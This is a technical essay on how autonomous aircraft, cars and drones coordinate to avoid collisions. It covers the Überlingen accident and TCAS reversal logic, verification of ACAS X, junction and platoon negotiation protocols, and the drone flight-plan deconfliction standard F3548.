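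Either plan would probably have worked if both aircraft had followed it. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet when the aircraft met, so the Boeing would have passed well above it by staying at 36,000 feet. They collided because the Boeing followed TCAS and the Tupolev followed the controller. The controller did not know about the TCAS advisories, and the Boeing's crew had no reason to expect the Tupolev to descend.

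TCAS then made the situation worse by strengthening its advisories. When the Boeing's crew obeyed "increase descent", the vertical distance between the aircraft shrank. Descending faster would have been right if the Tupolev had been level or climbing. The computers on the two aircraft do not coordinate when they strengthen advisories, and the Tupolev received its stronger advisory 14 seconds after the Boeing.

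A reversal might have helped, by telling the Boeing to climb while the Tupolev went down. Version 7 allowed one only if:

- at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory,
- at least four seconds remained before the calculated collision,
- the new directions promised more separation than the old ones, and more than 100 feet, and
- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

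BFU found that the encounter did not meet the conditions. The last condition is especially hard to meet when two aircraft descend side by side, because they stay at nearly the same altitude until they collide.

### New rules and new logic

In October 2002, three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller says before, during or after it. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre against an advisory. The FAA now gives the same guidance, except where obeying would endanger the flight or the crew can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. Controllers must not contradict an advisory once a crew has reported it.

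The rule that pilots always follow TCAS matters more than the rule for controllers, because it protects the agreement between the aircraft even if the controller never learns of it. In 2002, ICAO already had a procedure under which controllers should not try to change an aircraft's flight path after its crew reported an advisory. It could not help at Überlingen because the Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it. By then the controller had already given both of his instructions, and he did not hear the report. BFU also recommended that aircraft send advisories to controllers automatically.

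Pilots may still disobey, so engineers also changed the reversal logic, which took several attempts. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004), from the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, describes an early proposal that could improve only half of one class of cases. It was limited by the tie-break rule, under which the aircraft with the lower Mode S address controls the choice of direction. This rule works well when both aircraft cooperate, but an address has nothing to do with whether a crew is obeying, so in roughly half of all encounters the wrong aircraft would be in control.

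The eventual fix, version 7.1, detects a "vertical chase", in which both aircraft climb or descend together because one is not following its advisory, and can reverse the advisories. It also replaces the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster, when the correct response was always to reduce vertical speed. Standards bodies in the US and Europe approved the new version in 2008, and it is now mandatory in European airspace, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*.

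The faulty version had also been simulated extensively before airlines used it. Chludzinski (1999) evaluated version 7 on about two million simulated encounters between TCAS aircraft, based on real US flight tracks, and one of the main goals was to study the new coordinated reversals. The weakness was discovered only after airlines had started using the system. For version 7.1, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2009) examined more than eight million simulated encounters. More runs help with rare combinations of events, but they can show what happens when a crew disobeys only if the simulation includes disobedient crews.

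The FAA cites safety studies in which TCAS still reduced near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, though it would cause a few that would not otherwise have happened.

### Proving that an advisory is safe

ACAS X instead chooses advisories using a table of scores computed in advance and carried on the aircraft. To produce the table, engineers built a model of aircraft encounters that gives the probability of each next state after each action. They attached a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and a small one to each advisory, then calculated a score for each action in each state from its expected result. In flight, the system estimates the scores for its exact situation from nearby entries and, with some additional rules, picks the best action.

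The size of this table makes it hard to verify. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) report that the table's core defines more than 29 million regions in five dimensions, giving at least half a trillion cases to consider. They regard direct verification of the whole system as infeasible.

Researchers worked out a safe region for each advisory. The region contains the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory in any permitted way will never have a near mid-air collision. If ACAS X issues an advisory inside its safe region, we know the advisory is safe without examining how the table produced it.

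A simple case shows how the boundary arises. Suppose an intruder (the other aircraft) is flying level, straight towards an aircraft at the same altitude, at a closing speed of 480 knots (810 feet per second). The advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more.

1. A pilot who does the minimum accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches 25 feet per second after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet.
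2. The remaining 61 feet of the required 100 take another 2.4 seconds, so the aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds in total.
3. During that time the distance shrinks by about 4,500 feet, and at the end of it the intruder must still be at least 500 feet away.
4. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft are more than about 5,000 feet apart when the pilot starts to climb. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, the limit rises to about 9,000 feet, or 1.5 nautical miles.

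Climbing harder than this only makes the pilot safer. The proofs use symbols rather than particular numbers, so they can also apply to other aircraft and to new versions of ACAS X.

The reasoning has two stages. The first gives a condition that must hold at every point of the flight path, which an onboard computer could not check point by point. The second turns that condition into a formula the computer can evaluate immediately. Both stages originally took a lot of manual work in a theorem prover. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, 2022) automates the second stage for two-dimensional motion. The method traces the paths of a moving shape's outermost corners, which mark the edges of the area it sweeps. Tracing the corners misses a small notch wherever the shape changes direction, so the formula checks those points separately.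 Without that check, the method would classify some collisions as safe.

### Two pilots as players in a game

The first ACAS X proofs assumed that the intruder kept a constant horizontal and vertical velocity. The result in the example above depends almost entirely on that assumption. If the intruder also starts climbing at 25 feet per second, the aircraft gains no height on it, and no starting distance is large enough for the climb to separate them.

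The Überlingen collision shows that this problem arises in practice. The Tupolev was only just leaving level flight when the advisories came, so a calculation that extended its level path in a straight line would have classed the Boeing's descent as safe.

Cleaveland and colleagues therefore modelled the encounter as a game between two players. Earlier models were hybrid systems, which combine sudden decisions (a new advisory) with continuous motion (the flight itself), but in which one side makes all the decisions. A hybrid game gives each aircraft independent choices. Each round of the game proceeds as follows:

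1. The system issues an advisory, which must lie within the safe region.
2. The aircraft's own pilot chooses a vertical acceleration, up to a maximum *a*.
3. The intruder chooses its own vertical acceleration, up to a maximum *c*. The first pilot has to choose without knowing this.
4. Both aircraft move according to the equations of motion for any length of time, and then the next round begins.

The question is whether the first pilot has a winning strategy, meaning a way to respond that avoids a near mid-air collision whatever the intruder does. A strategy that works against the worst possible moves also works when the intruder's pilot is confused or following somebody else's instruction, so there is no need to assume that the intruder wants to crash. The strategy requires milder manoeuvres when the other pilot helps.

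Cleaveland and colleagues proved that winning strategies exist in three groups of models, and checked the proofs by computer. In the first group, the pilot follows a single advisory forever. The second covers a limited time. In the third, the pilot follows one advisory for a while and then another forever, which is closer to how the system operates. In some models the intruder can change its vertical speed, and in one of the single-advisory models it can also turn.

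The main limitation is the bound *c*. No strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft, so the proofs have to assume that the intruder's acceleration stays within limits that the first aircraft can overcome. This is reasonable for two airliners, but less so for an airliner and a fighter jet. The proofs also show only that a winning strategy exists. The pilot still has to carry it out, and the proofs do not show that ACAS X always chooses advisories from inside the safe region.

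The game also has no coordination message. This makes the guarantee stronger in one way, since it does not depend on the other aircraft keeping to an agreement. But the proofs do not establish that two ACAS X computers always agree on opposite directions, or that they do so in time.

### Searching for likely failures

Stress testing can run the actual collision avoidance software, whereas the proofs use a simpler model of it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports tests on prototypes of ACAS X that the FAA provided while it was still developing the system.

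Ordinary simulation draws encounters at random, so it can easily miss a failure that requires an unlucky combination of events over many steps. If ten things could happen at each of 50 steps, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible sequences.

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for near mid-air collisions in a simulator that contains the collision avoidance system and its surroundings. The algorithm chooses the disturbances, which are the random influences on the encounter. It builds a tree of possible sequences of disturbances and spends more effort on branches that have looked promising so far, while still trying some that it has explored less. It only needs control over the simulator's random number generator, not access to the software's inner workings, because the same starting number always reproduces the same encounter.

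The algorithm looks for the most probable failure because almost every system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough. If an oncoming car swerves into another's lane at the last moment, for example, no software can prevent the crash. The method treats disturbances as independent from one step to the next, so the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Two mild disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each are therefore ten times as likely as a single extreme one with a probability of 0.001, and more useful for engineers to know about.

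Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions in two- and three-aircraft encounters. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel and searched for cases in which ACAS X failed but TCAS did not. Such cases matter because a new system can be safer on average than the one it replaces and still be worse in some situations that the old one handled well. The researchers passed their results to the ACAS X developers, who could use them to improve the design and assess its risks.

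Like any simulation, this method cannot prove that no failures remain, and its estimates of which failures are likely are only as good as the probabilities in the simulator. If the model makes it almost impossible for a crew to disobey an advisory, the algorithm will rank a repeat of Überlingen far down the list. The game proofs, by contrast, cover every manoeuvre within the limits, however improbable, but they show little about the real software.

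### Aircraft that cannot answer

Two aircraft can coordinate only if both have suitable equipment. TCAS can issue coordinated advisories when the other aircraft also has TCAS II. If the other aircraft has only a transponder that reports its altitude, the TCAS crew still gets an advisory to climb or descend, but TCAS cannot restrict what the other aircraft does. If the transponder does not report altitude, the crew gets only a traffic advisory. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

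The international rules have included ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large airliners, since 3 November 2022, when the provisions in ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* became applicable. The amendment also covers ACAS Xo, which prevents unwanted alerts when aircraft approach parallel runways or their pilots are keeping apart by sight. The ACAS X family also includes ACAS Xu for larger drones and ACAS sXu for small ones.

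Differences in equipment matter more with drones. An airliner's TCAS cannot detect a small drone that has no transponder, so the drone has to do all the avoiding. If a drone has a transponder but no coordination link, the airliner may climb to avoid it. If the drone independently climbs too, the two could end up in a vertical chase with no way to agree on a reversal. Such a drone should probably leave the choice of vertical direction to the airliner and make sure its own manoeuvre cannot cancel out the airliner's.

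## Road vehicles asking permission to cross or join a platoon

Unlike two airliners on a collision course, cars usually have time to ask each other's permission, because a car that gets no answer can stop at the edge of a junction and ask again. Since waiting is safe, the other car can also refuse, which TCAS normally does not allow an aircraft to do.

Researchers have proved properties of two such negotiations. In one, a car asks to turn left across oncoming traffic. In the other, a car asks to join a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control.

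### Whom a car must ask

*Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller, 2019) describes a protocol for junctions without traffic lights. A car with lower priority under the traffic rules may cross first if the higher-priority cars agree. Each car that agrees must stay out of the junction until the lower-priority car has left.

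A car first uses a priority matrix to work out which vehicles it must ask for permission. Each lane has a matrix with a row for each manoeuvre (left, straight on, right) and a column for each other direction from which traffic arrives. "True" means the car has priority over that traffic, and "False" means it must ask. For a car on the main road of a four-way junction where traffic drives on the right, the only "False" entry is for turning left across the oncoming lane.

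The matrix identifies lanes, and a car's membership is the set of vehicles in those lanes that matter to it. Every car regularly uploads its position and speed to a server. A cloud service then works out which higher-priority cars could reach the junction before the asking car has had time to ask and cross, allowing for unusually fast driving. The service makes a separate list for each manoeuvre and recalculates the lists at fixed intervals. A car may ask only if the data behind its list are less than two intervals old and it can reach every car on the list by radio. If a valid list is empty, the car may cross without asking.

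The two drones in the earlier example already knew about each other, but a car at a junction may be missing from the list. That car receives no request and makes no promise, so an incomplete list can be as dangerous as a broken promise.

### Granting and refusing

Suppose a car wants to turn left and one oncoming car has priority. The turning car sends a request (GET), and the oncoming car answers GRANT or DENY. After crossing, the turning car sends RELEASE, which ends the oncoming car's obligation to wait.

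The oncoming car decides by predicting when it and the turning car will each occupy the junction. It assumes normal speeds, then widens both intervals because predictions further ahead are less reliable. In their simulations, Casimiro and colleagues moved each end of an interval outwards by a quarter of the time remaining until it. Suppose the turning car would be in the junction from 3 to 6 seconds from now. Its widened interval runs from 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 seconds to 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 seconds. If the oncoming car expects to be there from 11 to 13 seconds from now, its widened interval starts at 8.25 seconds. The intervals do not overlap, so it can grant the request. If it expected to arrive in 9 seconds, its interval would start at 6.75 seconds and it would refuse, even though the original predictions leave a gap of three seconds.

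This rule is selfish, as Casimiro and colleagues acknowledge. A car agrees only if it predicts that it won't have to slow down, even where a short delay for it would spare several others a long wait. The advantage is that the ordinary traffic rules still apply as long as the radio works.

A car may promise to wait for only one other car at a time, so it also refuses a request if it has already promised another car. If two cars ask each other at about the same time, the earlier request wins, and a tie goes to the car with the lower ID number.

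With more cars, the limit of one promise can keep every requester from getting permission. Suppose that two cars need permission from A and B. Because of message delays, A grants the first car's request and B grants the second's. A then refuses the second car and B refuses the first, so both requesters withdraw and try again, and this can repeat indefinitely. Casimiro and colleagues suggest making the car with the newer request back off long enough for the other to collect all its grants.

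### Losing a GRANT, then a RELEASE

Suppose the cars ignore any message more than half a second old, and the oncoming car's GRANT gets lost. As in the drone example, the oncoming car already has to wait, and the turning car does not treat silence as permission. The turning car waits one second, long enough for a message each way, then sends RELEASE to cancel the request, and after another second it asks again. By now the oncoming car is only 9 seconds away. The turning car has had to slow down, so it still needs 3 seconds to reach the junction and 6 to clear it. The widened intervals overlap, so the oncoming car answers DENY. The turning car waits until the other has passed, so the lost message causes a delay but no danger at any point.

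If the RELEASE is lost too, the oncoming car still has a promise on record and must stop at the junction, where the turning car may also be waiting. The turning car keeps asking to cross, so the two cars are stuck only until messages get through again. A GRANT then lets the turning car cross, while a DENY makes it send another RELEASE, which frees the oncoming car.

If the GRANT arrives and the turning car crosses but its final RELEASE is lost, an oncoming car that relied on that message alone would wait forever. The oncoming car therefore also compares the turning car's reported position with a map at regular intervals, and cancels its promise once the turning car is outside the junction and driving away. The simulated cars reported their positions every half second, so a lost RELEASE should cause only a short delay.

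### A timer or an explicit release

In an earlier version of the protocol, each grant expired after a fixed time instead of ending with an explicit RELEASE, so a lost message could not leave a car waiting forever. However, a timer does not measure whether the junction is clear. If a grant lasts eight seconds and the turning car stalls in the junction after four, the grant still expires four seconds later, and a second car may get permission to enter. Unless some other safety system detects the stalled car, they will collide. The expiring grant in the drone example has the same weakness.

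| Event | Grant that expires on a timer | Grant with explicit release |
|---|---|---|
| The car crosses, but its last message gets lost | The other car goes when the timer runs out | The other car goes once position reports show that the junction is clear |
| The car stalls in the junction | The other car may enter and hit it | The other car waits |
| The car crosses, but its radio stays dead | The other car goes when the timer runs out | The other car waits, unless its own sensors can show that the junction is clear |

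Explicit release risks deadlock instead of collision, and the position checks prevent most of the deadlocks. This is a good tradeoff for cars but would be a worse one for fixed-wing aircraft, which use fuel and space circling while they wait.

Even so, explicit release protects a stalled car only from the cars that granted its request. A car that arrives on the main road a minute later was too far away to be on the original list. Because it has priority over left-turning traffic, its own list may well be empty, and the protocol then lets it enter without asking. Only the stalled car's position reports or the arriving car's sensors could prevent a collision. Casimiro and colleagues rely on both. They require a delayed car to keep reporting its position, and they give every car a separate system for estimating risk.

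### What the proofs cover

Casimiro and colleagues prove a safety theorem that holds even when messages are late or lost. Their progress theorem, that cars keep getting across, holds only if every message arrives in time. Progress depends on messages because a car needs permission to enter, which it cannot get while its radio is not working.

Both theorems prove less than their names suggest. The safety theorem shows that the cars follow the rules: they ask everyone on a valid list, give grants only under the stated conditions, and enter only with the grants they need. It does not show that cars following these rules never collide. For that, Casimiro and colleagues rely on their Assumption 4.1, which states that if a car has received all its grants in time and starts to cross immediately, the crossing is safe and no higher-priority car has to slow down.

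Assumption 4.1 holds only under several conditions. The list must be complete, but the researchers prove completeness only for periods in which every message arrives in time. If messages are lost, the cars still follow the rules but may be using an incomplete list. The cars must also drive roughly as predicted. A 25% margin suited simulated cars that kept closely to a standard speed, but human drivers may well need a larger one. Finally, the turning car must not break down halfway through the turn. The researchers assume that permanent breakdowns don't happen and rely on the risk estimator to handle unexpected stops.

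The printed algorithm also seems to have a gap. While a car waits for answers, it ignores any vehicle that has dropped off its list, since that vehicle is no longer relevant. But if the cloud service finds that a relevant vehicle is out of radio range, it marks the list as invalid and empties it. The asking car checks for that mark when it sends its request, but not when it counts the answers. If the list becomes invalid in between, no answers appear to be missing, and the car may proceed without having received any grants. The rule that defines a full set of grants also allows this, because it requires answers only from vehicles that are on both the old list and the current one, so a proof that the algorithm follows the rule can miss the mistake. Checking for the mark again when counting the answers would probably fix the problem.

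The progress theorem shows that a waiting car will cross, assuming that every direction repeatedly gets a period in which the car's list is valid and empty, meaning it has nobody to ask. The theorem does not show that asking gets a car across sooner, and a car facing an endless stream of main-road traffic could wait forever. Casimiro and colleagues suggest changing the default priorities periodically, much as traffic lights do.

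They also assume that attentive software agents control all the vehicles, follow the traffic rules and share a clock. A single ordinary car without a radio breaks this assumption, because it cannot upload its position or answer a request.

### Simulated left turns

Casimiro and colleagues simulated the left turn with negotiation alone, with the risk estimator alone, and with both. The risk estimator is a runtime monitor that compares each car's apparent intention with what the priorities require. If it estimates a probability above 75% that a car is going when it should stop, it triggers an emergency stop, which overrides any permission the car has negotiated. The protocol must send each grant to the risk estimator, because the estimator would otherwise treat an agreed crossing as a violation and trigger an unnecessary stop.

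The turning car always started 65 metres from the centre of the junction. The oncoming car started at 29 distances, from 13 to 125 metres, with ten runs at each. In some tests the researchers made the position data noisier. In others they cut the turning car's communication at one of three distances from the junction, for one, two or three time units. The longest outage lasted two seconds, since each unit was 0.67 seconds according to the master's thesis behind the work, *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (Ekenstedt, 2019). In a final test the turning car sent all the right messages but ignored the priorities and drove on.

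The table totals the results for each type of test. Each case is one starting distance under one set of conditions, and it counts if at least one of its runs went wrong. A dangerous situation is any in which the fronts of the cars came within four metres of each other, including collisions.

| Test | Cases | Risk estimator alone: collisions / dangerous | Negotiation alone: collisions / dangerous | Both: collisions / dangerous |
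|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 29 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisier positions | 58 | 6 / 16 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Radio outage | 261 | 34 / 77 | 0 / 8 | 1 / 1 |
| Turning car ignores the rules | 29 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 4 | 2 / 3 |

When it worked alone, the oncoming car's risk estimator detected every dangerous situation, but often too late to avoid a collision, because it typically reacted when the turning car was about a second from the junction. At least half of its emergency stops were false alarms. When the cars negotiated who would go first before a conflict arose, and both obeyed the result, there were far fewer emergency stops. Without outages, the oncoming car usually lost less than a tenth of a second.

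An outage just before the turning car reached the junction caused longer delays, because the oncoming car had to wait for it to start communicating again.

Adding the risk estimator to negotiation reduced the dangerous cases under noise and outages from nine to one. But the remaining case was a collision, and negotiation alone had no collisions in those tests. It happened when the outage was longest and closest to the junction. Casimiro and colleagues could not say whether the outage had made both systems fail or the simulation contained an error. One case is not enough to show that the combination is worse than negotiation alone.

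Negotiation made little difference against the car that ignored the rules, and all three set-ups had at least one collision. This is unsurprising, because a protocol based on permission cannot stop a car that doesn't wait for it.

The simulations were easier than real traffic because they involved only two cars and one manoeuvre, and every message arrived instantly except during the outages. The cars also followed the same speed model that they used to predict each other, which makes the predictions more accurate than they would be on a real road.

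### Joining and leaving a platoon

The pseudocode that Casimiro and colleagues give for comparing occupancy intervals has its return values reversed. It returns "True", which elsewhere means that a grant is safe, when the intervals overlap. This is presumably a slip in the write-up, since cars running it would have granted exactly the dangerous requests. The mistake would not have shown up in the proof, which assumes that the comparison works.

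Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, addressed this problem by checking the program that makes the vehicle's decisions. In their platoons, a professional driver drives the lead vehicle, and the others follow automatically about 5 metres apart. A car that wants to join between two vehicles negotiates with the leader:

1. The car asks the leader for a particular position.
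2. If the platoon is not full, the leader tells the vehicle behind that position to open a gap of about 17 metres.
3. When that vehicle reports that the gap is ready, the leader sends the car its agreement.
4. The car's driver changes lane by hand.
5. The car switches on automatic speed control and closes up on the vehicle in front.
6. Within 20 metres of that vehicle, it switches on automatic steering and tells the leader that it has joined.
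7. The leader tells the vehicle behind to close the gap again and sends the car a final confirmation.

A car that joins at the rear doesn't need a gap, so the leader can agree at once. To leave, a member asks the leader and waits for permission. It then drops back to the maximum spacing, switches to manual control, changes lane and reports that it has left.

Safety depends on the order of these steps. A driver who changed lanes before step 3 might move into a gap of only 5 metres. The joining car relies on a commitment by the vehicle behind to hold the gap open, even though the two never negotiate directly.

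### Checking the decisions and the timing separately

Each vehicle has a decision-making agent, a program that determines when to ask permission, change lane or switch on a controller. Other software steers and brakes, and Kamali and colleagues left verifying that software to standard methods from control engineering. They wrote the agent in Gwendolen, a programming language with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored fact, such as that the leader's agreement has arrived. The plan for changing lane can run only if the agent has that belief and the goal of joining.

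Because the reasons for each action are explicit, a model checker can examine them. The tool AJPF runs the agent's own code with every possible combination of incoming messages and sensor reports. With it, Kamali and colleagues verified these properties, among others:

- A car that never believes the leader has agreed never starts to change lane.
- A car that never believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead never switches on automatic steering.
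- A member that never believes it has permission to leave never switches off automatic speed control.
- A car that has asked to join and receives agreement eventually starts to change lane, if it is not already in the right one.

The first three are safety properties and the last is a liveness property. Checking a single agent took around 12 hours, so checking a whole platoon this way was not feasible. AJPF also could not check timing requirements.

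For the whole platoon, the researchers therefore built a second, simpler model. It reduces each agent to the messages and commands it exchanges, and gives every physical action a minimum and maximum duration. They used another tool, Uppaal, to check this model for a leader and three other vehicles, which took less than three seconds. The checks showed that a car receives agreement to join only after the vehicle that will be behind it has opened a gap, that a request to join always leads to a gap, and that the gap closes afterwards. They also showed that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50 seconds.

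Results about two different models do not automatically add up to a result about the real system. Kamali and colleagues prove that theirs do, for two reasons:

- The AJPF check allows messages and sensor reports to arrive after any delay. Real surroundings can produce only some of those sequences, so a property that holds for all of them also holds on the road.
- The Uppaal check leaves out the agent's reasoning. This does not affect the timing because the agent's program contains no delays of its own.

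Each part of a requirement must also fall entirely within one of the checks. "The car finishes within five seconds" is only about time, and "the car believes it has started" is only about belief, so a single tool can check each one. The method does not cover "within five seconds, the car believes it has started", which combines time and belief. The proof is for two vehicles, but Kamali and colleagues state that it generalises easily to more.

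The link between the program and the timed model is less secure because the researchers built the timed model by hand. They described its behaviour in logical formulas and verified those formulas on the program, but hoped eventually to generate the model automatically. Their published figures show why this would help. Changing lane is said to take 15 to 25 seconds, and opening a gap, closing a gap and closing up 5 to 15 seconds each. Joining should therefore take 30 to 70 seconds, but the verified range is 50 to 90, which would fit if every step took five seconds longer than stated. This may be just a misprint, but a model with the wrong durations could pass every check and still fail to match what vehicles do on the road.

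### False beliefs and late messages

The AJPF properties concern an agent's beliefs, which can be false. A car that wrongly believes the leader has agreed may change lane into traffic without violating any of these properties. The timed model partly addresses this because its leader agrees only when the gap exists. But vehicles in that model exchange messages directly, so it does not cover messages that are lost or altered in transit.

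The verified program also lacks the two procedures for late messages, which keep the platoon in a safe formation during a short communication delay and break it up after a long one. Adding them produced so many combinations that AJPF could not verify any property. The checks therefore leave out the communication failures that make agreement between vehicles difficult.

The leader's timer also brings back the problem of the expiring grant. If the joining car doesn't report within the time the remaining steps should take, the leader tells the vehicle behind the gap to close it. This prevents a deadlock when a driver fails to change lane. But a slow driver might already be halfway across, or the car might have joined and its report been lost. The vehicle behind would then start to close an occupied gap, and its distance-keeping control, which Kamali and colleagues did not verify, would have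 to prevent a collision. It would probably be safer for the leader to ask the vehicle behind to confirm with its own sensors that the gap is empty, as a waiting car at the junction checks that the other has left.

### Standard messages and track trials

Cars from different manufacturers can negotiate only if they use the same messages. SAE J3186, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), defines a set of these messages for vehicle-to-vehicle use. The European specification, ETSI TS 103 561, has taken longer. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu, January 2026) still called it an ongoing standard.

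They implemented its messages in a prototype car with a Highway Pilot, a level 3 system that drives the car under certain conditions but requires a human to take over on request. On a proving ground, the prototype and a neighbouring car negotiated a cut-in in real time. The neighbouring car sent a message that it intended to cut in, and the prototype slowed down to open a gap. The two cars exchanged further messages to coordinate their timing and paths, and the neighbouring car moved in. The manoeuvre is much like joining a platoon, except that there is no leader. The car that has to open the gap negotiates directly with the other car, so it learns the other car's plan first-hand.

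Pons Serra, Codina Bartumeus and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections*, tested the same kind of message at a junction on a closed test track. They included the paths of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, whom the protocol of Casimiro and colleagues leaves out. A central algorithm coordinated the manoeuvres, which shortened crossing times, improved traffic flow and lowered the risk of collision compared with no cooperation. In tests of unpredictable situations involving vulnerable road users, negotiation took extra time, but the vehicles still manoeuvred safely. The delay matters because any prediction of when the junction will be clear is older by the time everyone has agreed.

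Negotiation is harder on public roads than on test tracks because many road users cannot take part. Klimke, Mertens and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches*, tested cooperative planning in public traffic at junctions without signals. *Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Prioritization of Public Transport and Emergency Vehicles* (2026) describes a trial of implicit coordination with ordinary cars, public transport and emergency vehicles. In this approach, vehicles signal consent through their planned paths. A junction protocol would have to give an ambulance a high priority that moves with it, but the priority matrix assigns priorities by lane.

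Successful trials are good evidence that cars can send, receive and act on these messages quickly enough, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. A car seldom stalls in a junction just after receiving permission to cross, so ordinary test drives may never include this. Test teams would have to stop the car there deliberately, and block individual GRANT and RELEASE messages, to find out whether the other cars wait.

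## Drone operators coordinating flight plans before take-off

In some American suburbs, rival delivery companies fly drones over the same streets, beyond the sight of any pilot. The companies keep the drones apart mainly by comparing flight plans before take-off, which engineers call strategic deconfliction. A drone whose plan conflicts with another can wait safely on the ground, but a company usually gains nothing by making room for a rival.

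The main technical standard is ASTM International's F3548, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). Under F3548, each operator uses a software service that exchanges plans with the other operators' services. ICAO's definition of strategic deconfliction includes negotiation, but F3548 has no procedure for it. Conflicts are settled first by priority and then by the order in which operators planned their flights.

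### From a plan to a flight

1. The service turns the flight into an operational intent, a set of adjoining or overlapping volumes of airspace. Each volume has a start time, the earliest the drone might enter, and an end time, the latest it might leave. The volumes include a margin for wind, navigation errors and late departure. A delivery usually needs a chain of small volumes, while a survey might use one large one.
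2. The service looks for other plans nearby in a shared directory, the discovery and synchronization service. The directory holds only each plan's approximate location and the contact details of the service that manages it. Because it uses a coarse map, it finds every real overlap and also some plans that are merely close. The service then asks the other services directly for their exact volumes.
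3. The service checks for conflicts. Two plans conflict if a volume in one shares at least one point with a volume in the other and their times overlap.
4. If there is no forbidden conflict, the service enters the plan in the directory. The plan is now "Accepted", and later flights must take it into account.
5. When the operator is ready to fly, the service changes the plan to "Activated". After the flight, it ends the plan and deletes it.

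Rivals don't need to know how a drone performs, because the operator's own service has already built that into the volumes.

### Who has to replan

F3548 leaves the priority levels to the regulator. A lower-priority flight must plan around a higher-priority one. If two flights have equal priority and the regulator does not allow them to overlap, the one planned first keeps its airspace. FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024), which the agency uses to assess these services, treats conflicts as not permitted. Slides in FAA's *Operator Consortium Discussion* list emergencies, military flights, air ambulances and law enforcement among the operations that need priority. If two ordinary deliveries conflicted, the one planned first would therefore keep its airspace.

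In F3548, ASTM deliberately standardised only conflict detection, so that each service could resolve conflicts in its own way. If a service cannot find a free route before take-off, the flight is not accepted. A conflict that arises in the air needs last-second avoidance or another form of arbitration, which the standard does not cover.

This process is closest to intent sharing, but a filed plan also works as a reservation because everyone else has to plan around it. The second company doesn't ask the first for permission or get any promise from it.

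NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance* says that under an earlier NASA design, operators could in certain cases negotiate the shared use of overlapping volumes without replanning. In Wing's *A conversation with Mike Glasgow*, the co-chair of the ASTM working group says that negotiation between services will come later and will help with fairness. ASTM began revising F3548 in February 2023, with negotiation, priority and fairness among the topics (ASTM, 2023). Operators in Dallas were still using the 2021 edition in June 2026.

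For now, people do most of the negotiating between companies. In the United States, service providers sign a governance agreement and sit on an operational and a technical committee, according to a working paper published by ICAO. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the agreement also covers how to resolve disputes.

### Filing early and reserving too much

Suppose company A's drone will leave at 14:00 to deliver a parcel 3 kilometres to the east, flying at 15 metres per second. The company could file a chain of ten volumes of airspace, each 300 metres long and 60 metres wide. The drone takes 20 seconds to cross each volume, and the company allows 20 seconds before and 20 seconds after, so it reserves each one for a minute.

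Company B wants to send a meal north across the sixth volume, which A has reserved from 14:01:20 to 14:02:20. B needs the volume from 14:02:00 to 14:02:40, so its drone has to leave a little over 20 seconds later than planned.

A could instead file a single box, 3 kilometres long and 1 kilometre wide, from 13:45 to 14:30, in case the parcel is late. Over the same range of heights, the box takes up 750 times as much airspace, counting area and time. B would then have to wait nearly half an hour or fly around it.

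A loses nothing by doing this. It can leave whenever it likes, and its drone is less likely to stray outside the reserved airspace. F3548 requires drones to stay inside their volumes for a specified share of flight time, and services must check each operator's record, so the rules penalise reserving too small a volume. ASTM intends volumes to be no larger than safety requires, but it sets no fairness requirements and only makes services log information that could inform such requirements later. The FAA asks services to explain how they chose their volume sizes, which might catch the most obvious cases of oversized volumes.

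First come, first served also favours A, because A knew about the parcel yesterday and B's customer ordered the meal at 13:50. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) points out that this rule generally puts operators with short planning horizons at a disadvantage. B's obvious response is to reserve airspace for meals that nobody has ordered yet. That would do similar damage to a false bid in an auction within a team, but unlike teammates, A and B do not share a goal.

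### What would be fairer

*Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites research showing that some fleets can suffer more delay than others depending on when they filed their plans. *FairFly* (2020) argues that the lack of an explicit fairness mechanism will discourage smaller operators from using drones at all. In its example, two missions each have ten minutes to finish. Giving one drone a one-minute path and the other a nine-minute path meets both deadlines but seems unfair if a more balanced solution exists.

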